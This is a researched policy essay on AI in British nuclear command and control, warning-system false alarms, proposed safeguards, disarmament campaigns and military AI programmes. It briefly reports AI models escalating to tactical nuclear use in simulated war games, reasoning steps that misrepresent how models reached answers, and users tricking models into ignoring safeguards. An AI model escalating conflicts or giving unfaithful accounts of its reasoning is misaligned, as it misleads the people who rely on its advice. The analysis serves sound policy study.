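A leader would find this very hard to act on. Officers could truthfully say that the system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks. The leader, with perhaps ten minutes to decide, would have to understand that the alarm was still almost certainly false. Many people would hear "99%" and conclude that an attack was almost certainly under way.

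The leader could not simply learn to ignore alarms, though. Suppose the same alarm sounded during a war, when the chance of an attack in that hour had risen to one in a thousand. The alarm would then be real about 91% of the time, even though the machine was no more accurate than before. The right response depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and estimating that requires judging the enemy's intentions. Petrov made this kind of judgement when he dismissed his alarm.

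An AI model is poorly suited to making judgements in a nuclear crisis. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train on, and that each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved. A model trained on other kinds of crisis may miss or misread the signals.

A second warning system can help a lot if it is truly separate. If another system with the same error rates also reported the attack in the peacetime example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, the chance that the attack was real would rise from 1% to 99%. If the second system instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms because both used the same satellite data, the chance would rise only to about 2%. An officer who checks an AI's conclusion by looking at the same AI-processed picture is closer to the 2% case, so the players in ELN's exercises were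 right to ask for separate sources.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for an American arms control group, notes that better software could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. The peacetime example doesn't show that AI makes these systems worse. If AI cut the false alarm rate in that example from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to about 50%. That would still be a terrible basis for launching nuclear weapons, but leaders would face far fewer false alarms.

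The strongest argument for using AI is that it could give leaders more warning time, which Messmer thinks they could use to calm a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* makes the same case for software that processes satellite and radar signals. Saltini accepts that AI might help distinguish between kinds of attack, and that it does not make mistakes from tiredness.

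These benefits depend on giving AI narrow tasks. Saltini favours uses with a limited scope, human oversight and a backup that works if the AI fails. She also sees a role in training and war games, where a model's odd inventions might be useful because they confront officers with unexpected situations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in an American security journal, adds planning and predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when parts will fail. A mistaken maintenance forecast could take a submarine out of service unnecessarily, but it would not cause a false warning of an attack on Britain.

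Even if AI speeds up an assessment, leaders may not get more time to decide. The participants in Rome warned that people could spend the time saved checking the computer's answer. Commanders may also prefer to use it to act sooner rather than give a president longer to think. The head of US Strategic Command told senators in 2025 that his command was adding AI to "accelerate human decision-making", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025).

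A British prime minister should have less need to hurry than a leader whose missiles sit in known silos, because Britain could retaliate later from a submarine, provided the enemy could not find it. Britain therefore need not launch on a warning alone, and a slow warning system with a high threshold for raising an alarm would be safer for it than a fast one.

### Can AI find the submarines?

BASIC has studied this problem since before most of the field was interested in AI. In 2015 it began working with British Pugwash on technologies that might threaten submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and held discussions with senior scientists, according to BASIC's *Technological Risk*. Its current project with the Federation of American Scientists extends the work to land-based missile launchers. The partners are looking at technology already in development or likely to arrive within five to ten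 years, and plan to brief officials, hold workshops and publish. The project is due to last two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025), so it should run until late 2027. BASIC had published no results from it by May 2026.

When the project began, Sebastian Brixey-Williams, BASIC's executive director, said that nuclear stability "may be significantly compromised" if such launchers become detectable, whether the weapons belong to an ally or an adversary.

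It is unclear how close this is. Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, who lead the project for the American partner, told Carnegie that quantum sensors might one day detect a submarine through small magnetic or gravitational changes, but that the research was at an early stage. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, who also hold a Carnegie grant, were more sceptical. They saw little evidence that any nuclear-armed state had significantly changed its strategy because of technology from the past decade, and blamed some of the excitement on corporate and military interests. Their scepticism is useful because funding in the field now favours concern about new technology, but it doesn't settle the question for Britain, because the submarines now under construction will have to stay hidden for decades.

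### What newer models change

Some of the research has dated quickly. In 2023 Saltini reported that efforts to make deep learning interpretable had produced little, and she treated that year's language models as the most advanced AI a military might adopt. Today's models are far more capable, and many are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. An officer can read these steps, which is better than seeing only the answer, but they do not always accurately show how the model reached it.

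Saltini has kept her main objection. In the Carnegie interviews of October 2025, she and Tom Weis of the Rhode Island School of Design said that policymakers widely misunderstand reasoning models. These models can do very well on standard tests but still hallucinate or fail in conditions unlike their training. Users can also trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Since a nuclear crisis would be unlike almost anything in the training data, good results elsewhere are weak evidence of how a model would perform in one. Strong test results somewhat weaken the 2023 argument that language models make too many mistakes, but they don't weaken the argument that nobody can measure their mistakes in a nuclear crisis.

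Newer models have also tended to escalate. Researchers at King's College London ran 21 simulated war games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of them, according to The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026). Stronger models have since replaced all three, and a game has no real victims, so the result should not be read as a forecast.

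AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies directly to the King's study. It argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and that the real dangers are arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This is a fair objection to headlines about AI starting a war, but a weaker one to the study itself, because a model that tends to escalate could influence people as an adviser. The ELN exercises suggested that leaders who already favoured an attack would find such advice easier to accept.

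RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is more hopeful, arguing that AI will matter most by helping people to think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Long before any crisis, a staff officer could use a model to look for motives an adversary might have that colleagues had missed, which would broaden human judgement. Using the same model to summarise the options for a prime minister with ten minutes left to decide would be much more dangerous.

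Newer models have also made governments more dependent on the companies that build them. In March 2026 Chatham House discussed who controls AI when national security is at stake, after the United States designated the AI company Anthropic a national security threat. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI and National Security* (2026) summarises the discussion, which covered companies' growing leverage over states but not nuclear command. The Rome participants noted that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons, while officials know little about how companies design their models. They proposed restrictions on unannounced software updates, which could change a model after a ministry has tested it.

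### Comparing the remedies

The Firebreaks project began with a criticism by its partners, including the European Leadership Network, that nuclear experts have concentrated on the principle of a human in the loop, while their more specific proposals have been "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to write a menu of detailed policies and test them in tabletop exercises for the United States before turning to other countries. This order matters for Britain because a safeguard designed for an American president, who has land-based missiles and large warning networks, may not suit a country with one submarine on patrol.

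The Arms Control Association is the project's lead partner, and its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that military officials in every nuclear-armed state report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits of the safeguards. It also recommends that governments move away from plans for rapid retaliation. That would reduce the danger from a false alarm, whether a person, a radar or an AI model caused it.

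Saltini's proposed moratorium comes closest in this research to a ban on AI in NC3. A complete ban would be hard to define because rule-based programs have been part of these systems since the Cold War, so she targets the most advanced models in the most sensitive jobs. A moratorium would stop governments from racing to install technology they don't understand. But satellite images can't show whether a command centre uses a language model, and a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would be tempted to cheat too. The moratorium also wouldn't cover AI outside NC3, and Saltini warns that a faulty or hacked intelligence system elsewhere in the armed forces could still mislead the people who make nuclear decisions.

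Limits by function would, for example, allow AI to forecast repairs but forbid it to recommend a nuclear strike. In the 2025 brief, Saltini proposes setting these limits so that a failure of AI never leads to catastrophe. Applying this threshold means assessing the model, its job, and the human control and backups around it together. An opaque vision model might be acceptable as one of several checks on a radar but unacceptable as the only source of a warning. This approach fits the evidence better than a general ban, but it requires someone to trace where each system's output goes, because a harmless summary can become dangerous after it passes to other offices.

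The threshold is strict for a reason found in the study of existential risk, the Cambridge centre's speciality. In most fields, engineers can accept a rare failure because people will learn from it and rebuild. That reasoning does not apply to nuclear war. Small risks also add up over time. If a system had a 0.1% chance of causing a nuclear war each year, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance over 50 years would be nearly 5%.

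A shared pledge would be easier to obtain. In 2023 Saltini suggested that the P5 jointly promise to keep humans involved in critical nuclear decisions. Messmer suggests extending the agreement between Xi and Biden to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate declarations if a joint one proves too difficult. A pledge would require little of governments and give diplomats a basis for further agreements. But it would leave most of the problem unsolved, because a leader could keep the promise that a human would decide and still launch nuclear weapons after a false warning from an AI.

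Even the wording of a pledge can cause disagreement. The United States included a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons in its 2023 declaration on military AI but removed it later that year. According to American officials whom Saltini cites, some countries, including members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), worried that the sentence would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. Britain endorsed similar language at the 2024 military AI summit, and France, Pakistan and the United States accepted it, but China declined to support it.

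Testing standards would require evidence that a system works before anyone relies on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. The Rome participants listed features that reviewers might look for, including stronger checks that an order is genuine, technical locks that prevent certain actions, and failures that operators can see and manage.

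Nobody can directly test how a system would perform in a nuclear crisis. In the earlier example, the system would have to run for about three and a half years without a false alarm before testers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000. For a rate of one in a million, they would need about 340 years. They could run simulations much faster, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* cautions that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis. Good results might even create false confidence, because tests are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain.

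These remedies can work together, and the participants in Rome expected several layers of rules to be necessary. They also thought that governments should not wait for perfect verification before agreeing that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain could start with the measures that need no agreement from Russia or China. Ministers could set limits by function, order a fail-safe review and require a warning source that does not share data or software with the AI. They could publish the rules without revealing how the systems work, and have a security-cleared auditor check that the armed forces follow them.

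## Do disarmament campaigners want safeguards on AI or the end of nuclear weapons?

Disarmament campaigners mostly want the end of nuclear weapons, and they treat AI as one more reason for it. CND would still want to scrap Britain's weapons even if a fail-safe review found no fault in the country's nuclear software. But CND and its allies also ask for measures well short of abolition, some of which resemble the policy institutes' proposals.

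### CND's case against AI

In March 2025, CND told the Canary, a left-wing news website, that it strongly opposed AI both in nuclear weapons and in any system related to them (Pashby, 2025, *Potentially 'catastrophic' use of AI in nuke systems*). Responding to a minister's assurance about human political control, Sophie Bolt, CND's general secretary, asked how much a launch decision would depend on information from AI, even if only the Prime Minister could authorise it. She said the Prime Minister would probably still be "advised" by systems that detected a situation and proposed strategies for it.

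Saltini made nearly the same criticism in the same article, calling reliance on a human in the loop "dangerously simplistic". But Saltini would still let AI schedule maintenance, while Bolt wanted the government to leave the race altogether. Bolt argued that it would be "easier, cheaper and safer" to negotiate reductions and eventual disarmament than to pursue a technical goal that newer systems would soon overtake.

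Bolt's point about advice is good and fits the European Leadership Network's exercises, where players trusted AI most when it agreed with them. Her claim that disarmament would be easier is more doubtful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026 with no replacement ready, and inspections under it had stopped in 2022. Bolt also assumed that AI was already used in Britain's nuclear systems, which the minister had not confirmed.

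CND wants Britain to give up its nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. If Britain did, no software could mislead a prime minister into launching them, but the American, Russian and Chinese command systems would be as dangerous as before. A false alarm in one of them could still lead to a war that killed people in Britain.

### How much of CND's work concerns AI?

Very little of CND's campaigning on nuclear weapons deals with AI. Its *Nuclear weapons* page carried ten posts between September 2025 and January 2026. Their headlines were about the F-35A jets, American bombs, the budget, a party conference and the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists set to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. None was about AI. CND's website does list a campaign called "Future Warfare", where the subject would fit.

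CND's main legal argument is also about the jets. CND reports that two international lawyers it commissioned, Christine Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu, concluded that buying the F-35A would put Britain in clear breach of Article VI of the NPT, which contains the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The argument does not depend on there being AI in the aircraft or its command system.

The February 2026 issue of CND's magazine, *Campaign* (2026), has articles on the jets, trade unions, climate change and the veterans of British nuclear tests. No contributor mentions AI. Helen Jaccard, an American peace activist, comes closest when she suggests that a new arms control treaty could halt autonomous weapons, cyber warfare and weapons in space. AI does appear in *CND Weekly Digest*, a press digest for supporters, in which McCarrick (2025) linked to an article about deepfakes and nuclear weapons.

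CND's largest recent project, *People not Nukes* (2026), proposes spending £240 billion over thirty years on public services and climate action instead of nuclear weapons. That estimate of £8 billion a year is not extravagant, since CND puts the nuclear spending in the government's Defence Investment Plan at £64 billion or more over four years, or at least £16 billion a year. But CND has described the £240 billion both as the saving from scrapping the present system and as the saving from halting its replacement, which are different policies. Another page on its website still gives an older figure of "at least £205 billion". Some of the money would have to pay for dismantling warheads and submarines. The argument about spending doesn't depend on AI, and CND's summary of the project doesn't mention it.

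On 29 September 2026, CND took the same message to Liverpool, where Andy Burnham was giving his first Labour conference speech as Prime Minister. Protesters put up a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud and lay down beneath it as if dead. They wanted Burnham to reverse Britain's nuclear expansion and its permission for American weapons on British soil, according to the press release *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool* (McCarrick, 2026). The release has quotations about Donald Trump, recession and climate breakdown, but nothing about AI.

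CND may have judged its audience well in paying little attention to AI. A jet has a price, a delivery date and an airfield where supporters can protest. The government won't say whether its nuclear command system contains any AI, so campaigners have no comparable target. CND also wants the weapons scrapped whatever software they use, so detailed work on the software would change little.

However, ministers are making decisions about military software now, and campaigners who seldom discuss it have little to say about which decisions are worse.

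### *Stepping Back from the Brink*

The Nuclear Education Trust's latest report, *Stepping Back from the Brink* (Street, 2025), is much more detailed than CND's campaign material, but it also covers AI only briefly. It examines tactical nuclear weapons, which usually have a smaller explosive yield or shorter range than the weapons meant for an enemy's cities and missile silos. The Marmot Charitable Trust funded the report, and four outside readers, including a retired German colonel, helped with it. Street reviewed official doctrines, academic studies, opinion polls and the history of the Cold War. His findings therefore rely on published evidence, so they have the usual limits of outside research on secret policies.

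Street concludes that a small nuclear war is largely a myth. He cites a study which estimated that a one-kiloton bomb, far weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, would kill between 32,000 people (in Riyadh) and 353,000 (in Cairo) within twelve weeks if it exploded at ground level in a city. He also describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that used real war plans. Its players tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side back down, but the Soviet side responded with a huge attack, and the imagined exchange killed half a billion people.

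AI appears in the report's glossary and in short lists of disruptive technologies, beside cyber warfare and hypersonic missiles. Street thinks such technologies could add to escalation and make new treaties harder to agree, but he doesn't examine how a warning program might fail. He gives parliamentarians six questions to ask about the F-35A, on topics such as cost, American involvement and nuclear testing. None is about the software that would carry or inform an order to use its bombs. The recommendations in his executive summary don't mention AI.

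Some of Street's evidence is still relevant to AI. He doubts that highly stressed leaders would remember their training or consult plans for controlling escalation in the middle of a battle. If he is right, they would also struggle to follow a rule requiring them to question a computer's advice. He argues too that accurate conventional missiles threaten Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, a danger that a ban on AI in NC3 would not remove.

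### Doctors and scientists

Medact, the health workers' charity, opposes nuclear weapons on medical grounds. Its *Nuclear Weapons* page describes preventing nuclear war as a public health imperative, an argument that applies to any launch, whatever its cause. In the summer of 2025 Medact published a statement condemning the deployment of American nuclear weapons in Britain, and an appeal for the anniversary of Hiroshima. In its response to that year's Strategic Defence Review, Medact contrasted nuclear spending with the needs of public services, noting that Britain had raised its annual spending on the weapons by 17% in 2023, to £6.5 billion. None of these publications was about AI.

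Doctors elsewhere have called for both the end of nuclear weapons and safeguards on AI. *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* (Lin, 2025) describes an editorial in more than 120 medical journals that urged readers to make eliminating nuclear weapons a public health priority. The editorial also asked the nuclear-armed states to freeze their arsenals, stop developing new weapons and ensure that AI could never trigger a launch.

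Street quotes Phil Webber of Scientists for Global Responsibility on the jets. Webber warns that moving nuclear bombs out of their vaults and onto aircraft would signal that a strike might be imminent, so a false warning or a blunder could lead to disaster. He also says the F-35A would leave Britain dependent on regular American software upgrades. A foreign supplier could add AI through such an upgrade, though Webber wasn't writing about AI. The group also works on subjects far from nuclear command. With the investigative website Declassified UK, it estimated the carbon footprint of the British military and its suppliers at about 11 million tonnes a year.

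### Do safeguards make the weapons look acceptable?

Some abolitionists fear that safety measures help governments keep their weapons. If independent experts have approved the software, a minister can cite their approval in answer to people who call the weapons too dangerous to own. The United States reportedly dropped a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration because TPNW members and others had the same worry.

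*The Nuclear Seduction*, an academic book from around the end of the Cold War, makes a blunt version of the argument. It holds that most arms reduction treaties barely change the risk of nuclear war and serve mainly to make the leaders who sign them look like "responsible guardians of world peace". This claim is about treaties, so it supports the case against AI safeguards only by analogy. The book also makes an important exception for the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from ships and ground forces, which did substantially reduce the risk. A measure short of abolition can therefore be worth having even if politicians take the credit.

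American history offers better evidence that an attempt to make nuclear weapons more manageable can backfire. In 1974, as Street recounts, the Nixon administration added limited strikes to a war plan that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. Some American officials questioned whether a smaller option was any more plausible than the larger one, and leaders might have found it more tempting to use. AI could have a similar effect if a reputation for reliable warnings made a government more willing to keep its missiles ready to launch.

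More recent events are harder to interpret. In January 2022 the P5 issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races, and all five have kept modernising their weapons since. The statement didn't stop them, but that doesn't show that it helped them, because they had begun these programmes before signing it and would probably have continued anyway.

Governments have also sometimes both managed the danger of nuclear weapons and cut their number. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, including the American cruise missiles based in Britain. The hotline seems unlikely to have delayed this agreement by making nuclear weapons respectable. The fear that safeguards legitimise the weapons is reasonable, but nobody has shown that they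 generally do.

### Could an accident come first?

Supporters of risk reduction reply that disarmament is too far away to be the only plan. CND has campaigned for it since 1958, yet all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and China's stockpile grew from about 500 warheads to 600 in the year to January 2025. Even completed steps towards disarmament can be undone. Britain, for example, plans to return to air-dropped nuclear bombs.

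False alarms can still happen while negotiations continue. Street cites a team led by the American risk researcher Seth Baum, which compiled sixty incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. The team declined to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war because that would take too much guesswork. Martin Hellman, an American cryptologist, did give an estimate, putting the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at roughly 1% a year.

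Hellman's figure is too uncertain to be a forecast, but it is useful for testing the two arguments against each other. Suppose the risk stays at 1% a year until every state disarms, and is zero afterwards. If disarmament takes 30 years, the chance of a nuclear war before then is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Now suppose that safeguards on AI and other systems cut the yearly risk by a tenth, to 0.9%. The chance of war over the same 30 years falls to about 24%. But if the safeguards also made governments complacent, so that disarmament took 40 years, the chance would rise to about 30%, which is higher than it would have been without them. In this example, the safeguards lower the overall chance of war only if they delay disarmament by less than about three years and four months.

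Stronger safeguards that halved the yearly risk would be worth having even if they delayed disarmament by almost 30 years. If the nuclear-armed states are never going to disarm, safeguards cannot delay disarmament, so any that reduce the risk are worth having.

Nobody knows how much risk a safeguard on AI would remove, and there is no good evidence that one would delay disarmament at all. It would therefore be reckless to refuse a measure that clearly prevents accidents because it might also improve a government's image. But if a pledge removes almost no risk, even a small delay to disarmament could outweigh its benefit, so abolitionists are right to be unimpressed by a promise of human control that does nothing to improve the information those humans rely on.

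The abolitionists are also right that safeguards can't eliminate the risk of nuclear war. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations." Keeping a human in the loop doesn't remove that fallibility. In the example above, safeguards that halve the yearly risk still leave a 39% chance of nuclear war over a century.

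### Groups that ask for both

Many campaigners want both. *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks*, a briefing from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), treats AI as adding to a risk that was already unacceptable, and therefore as a reason to eliminate the weapons sooner. IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, also calls on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control "as we work toward the complete abolition of nuclear weapons". IPPNW set up a working group on AI in October 2025. In July 2026 it went to a meeting of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, to argue for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) and for a permanent barrier between AI and nuclear weapons.

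CND also combines the two aims, though it is less explicit about AI. Bolt told Pashby that research into AI's risks was "most definitely needed". In a guest article for CND's magazine, Jaccard proposed a one-year moratorium on exceeding the New START limits, a return to inspections and a halt to new missile defences, followed by the elimination of all nuclear weapons. CND itself called for stronger arms control and diplomacy when it condemned the Defence Investment Plan.

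Street's recommendations for Britain also mix safeguards with disarmament. He wants ministers to be open about nuclear spending and doctrine, and to make crisis stability a priority in P5 talks. He also wants them to cancel the F-35A purchase and send observers to TPNW meetings. Steve Barwick, the trust's chair, hoped the report would bring together people who put military defence first and those who put disarmament first. His invitation to the launch, which Salisbury CND posted online as *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2025), listed the defence minister Lord Coaker as an invited speaker.

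The abolitionists find it harder to agree on what should replace nuclear deterrence. Salisbury CND's *From Nuclear Deterrence to Democratic Resilience* (2025) advertised a paper from a London School of Economics group that wants Europe to rely on strong conventional defence of its frontline states and on more cohesive democracies. This might make disarmament look less risky to a government worried about Russia, but it would probably require the kind of military spending that CND wants to cut.

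A ban is the easiest AI safeguard for an abolitionist to accept, because a government that forbids a use of AI doesn't have to certify any nuclear software as safe. CND and the institutes would still disagree about the scope of the ban. IPPNW's demand covers command and control, so it would probably still allow AI that schedules repairs, which is Saltini's example. CND opposes AI in every system related to nuclear weapons, which would rule out that use too.

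## How do campaigns on autonomous weapons and military AI bear on nuclear risk?

CND has published little about which military systems use AI. Drone Wars UK and Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) investigate that question, while Article 36 and UNA-UK campaign for international rules on autonomous weapons. These four groups seldom write about nuclear war, but their subject is relevant to it because AI that finds and ranks conventional targets could speed up a war between nuclear-armed states.

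### The British part in Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of more than 250 organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners formed it in New York in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. Human Rights Watch, an American organisation, coordinated it at first, but British groups and researchers were prominent from the start. The founding members included Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, helped set up in 2009. The international Pugwash movement also joined at the beginning, so the coalition has always had a member with long experience of nuclear weapons.

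UNA-UK has coordinated the coalition's British campaign, which lobbies ministers and holds public events. At one event, Markus Campbell-Savours MP criticised the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review. According to UNA-UK, the review warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" but did not explain how Britain would ensure its own adherence. A RUSI researcher also spoke, and the panellists wanted Britain to take a stronger lead internationally. Drone Wars UK asks supporters to press their MPs to oppose killer robots.

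The groups are closely connected. Richard Moyes, who co-founded Article 36, had earlier worked at AOAV.

### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy, which asked the government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The group argued that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them is not really in control. To be in control, they would need to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to make a judgement, and have time to stop the attack.

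The paper was well timed, because talks on autonomous weapons began at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and diplomats from many countries took up Article 36's phrase. They never agreed on how to define it, and the principles that governments adopted in 2019 refer to human responsibility but do not use the phrase.

The Ministry of Defence also chose different words, promising "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase Drone Wars UK calls "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry has a reason to want flexibility, because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But "involvement" is much weaker than "control". An officer who set a drone's search area hours before it attacked would have been involved, but would not have controlled the individual attack in the way Article 36 wanted.

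Article 36 has had a chance to make its case inside the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that Moyes attended a meeting in December 2025 with academics and an executive from the arms company BAE. Members said that AI might leave people fewer opportunities to influence a system's output, so the ministry should create ways for them to disagree with it. This is close to Article 36's idea, but the minutes do not record who suggested it.

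The panel's influence was probably modest. It had last met in February 2025, and members asked for more frequent meetings. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reports that the ministry has since replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and comments that experts were "apparently being preferred to ethics".

### How Drone Wars UK tracks military AI

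In 2026 Drone Wars UK began a series of short briefings on companies that promote AI for warfare. The first, *The Datafication of War*, examines Palantir, an American company whose software helps armed forces and intelligence agencies analyse large amounts of data. It covers Palantir's leadership, products, work in British institutions and dealings with the Israeli and Ukrainian governments.

With the briefing came a list of 26 Ministry of Defence programmes that use AI for warfighting, with brief details and the current state of each. In Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, the group said that this was the first such list to its knowledge, and that other, classified programmes almost certainly existed. The list includes:

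- Project ASGARD, which helps the army find and strike targets;
- Startle and SyCoiEA, for the Royal Navy;
- a virtual assistant for the RAF's next combat aircraft;
- Spotter and Odyssey, which support Defence Intelligence;
- Project Castle, for cyber warfare.

The ministry refused to give Drone Wars UK or the national press any details of three RAF programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The public therefore knows that these programmes involve AI, but not whether they are for scheduling repairs or choosing targets.

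Drone Wars UK did not explain in its announcement how it had identified the 26 programmes. Its other investigations rely on tender notices, freedom of information requests and evidence to parliamentary committees. For example, the ministry published a tender in July 2025 for software to support ASGARD, and in January 2026 it named the companies that had won places on the contract, coincidentally also 26. Drone Wars UK used the two notices to show that the companies would work on the "decide" stage, between detecting a target and attacking it. It also found that the published figures did not make clear whether the £180 million to £216 million on offer was the total or the amount for each of five parts of the contract. In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) also reported the awards, along with critics' warnings about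 civilian casualties.

This method works well for programmes that need outside suppliers and appear in public notices. It is much less likely to reveal software inside NC3, where the ministry has strong reasons to avoid open tenders. None of the programmes that Drone Wars UK named in its announcement is nuclear.

### Is Britain spending £5 billion on military AI?

Drone Wars UK objects to both the scale and the purpose of British spending. In the group's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), its director, Chris Cole, listed what the government had promised in June's Defence Investment Plan for the four years to 2029/30. Most of the figures match the plan, but the one for AI does not.

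| Spending over four years | Drone Wars UK | Defence Investment Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | £5bn | Over £5bn for "autonomous systems" |
| Military AI | Over £5bn | No overall total |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn | £1.8bn |
| Munitions and weapons | £11bn | £11.1bn |

Cole seems to have counted the same £5 billion twice, once as drones and once as AI. In the plan, the UK government describes this money as funding for autonomous or uncrewed systems. The four programmes it lists specifically under AI total only £300 million. A separate table on new technology includes about £3.6 billion for "AI and autonomy", but the government does not say how much of that is for AI alone. It also says that AI will be part of many larger programmes, so nobody outside the ministry can work out the true total.

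The government has caused some of this confusion. Its plan uses "autonomous systems" in one place and "advanced uncrewed systems" in another. The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* described the £5 billion as being for "strike, protector and surveillance drones", but about a fifth of the money will go on equipment for finding sea mines.

Cole also wrote that annual military spending would rise from £54 billion to £80 billion, "a 27% increase". The 27% is the government's inflation-adjusted figure, and the rise in cash terms is nearly 50%.

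The £1.8 billion figure for the Digital Targeting Web is correct, and this programme matters more to the nuclear question than the disputed total. The web will connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces so they can strike faster. The UK government announced it in 2025 as an investment of more than £1 billion. The plan adds £5.5 billion for the digital networks that support it, and at least £17 billion for the web and those networks together between 2030 and 2035. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the Strategic Defence Review, said he preferred to call the web a "digital kill web". He told MPs that AI would manage its data under human supervision, and that the system could rank targets and assign weapons to them.

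### Civilian harm and the Minab strike

Since 2011, AOAV's Explosive Violence Monitor has published yearly data on the harm that explosive weapons cause. In autumn 2026, AOAV's director, Iain Overton, wrote a series of articles on military AI. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026) argued that as AI becomes harder to understand, its growing use in targeting raises urgent questions about who protects civilians and who is accountable for mistakes. Two weeks later he wrote about secrecy and weak oversight in Britain. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) then criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

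That last criticism is strong. Supporters of AI often say that it will make attacks more accurate, but a ministry that doesn't record how many civilians its attacks hurt cannot show that new software has reduced the number.

Drone Wars UK's main example of the danger comes from Iran. On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring naval site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps generate targets, and they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day, or one every 86 seconds.

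The group's account relies on an investigation by Bloomberg News, whose anonymous sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said staff had rechecked more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff had expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date information. Palantir has repeatedly said people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

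If the officials are right, the school was on the list because of old data, and people missed the mistake partly because they trusted the software to catch it. Saltini worried about the same kind of misplaced trust in nuclear command. The strike is better evidence for her argument than a simulation, because it involved trained staff in a real war, although the Pentagon has not yet published its own findings.

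### The case for adoption and for guardrails

British commanders think the greater danger is falling behind. In June 2026 Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, said that Britain would have a clear advantage if it kept up with the newest models. "If we don't, we'll lose," he added, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. He wanted military leaders to revise their assumptions about AI every six months. Such frequent revision is a reasonable response to how quickly the models are improving, but it leaves little time to test one model before the next arrives.

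Some analysts see more practical obstacles. According to *How the UK will fight wars in the age of 'killer robots'* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI said that some of the armed forces' essential programs were decades old and could not connect to one another. The ministry would have to modernise them before adding AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American policy institute CSIS, recommends building up a market of trusted suppliers and of firms that check whether military AI works.

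Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, accept that AI has military advantages, such as analysing huge amounts of data, offering commanders options and freeing people for more complex work. But they want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use it. Without these, they warn, rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also worry about Britain's dependence on American technology. Andy Burnham deepened that dependence in September 2026 with a new partnership on AI and autonomy.

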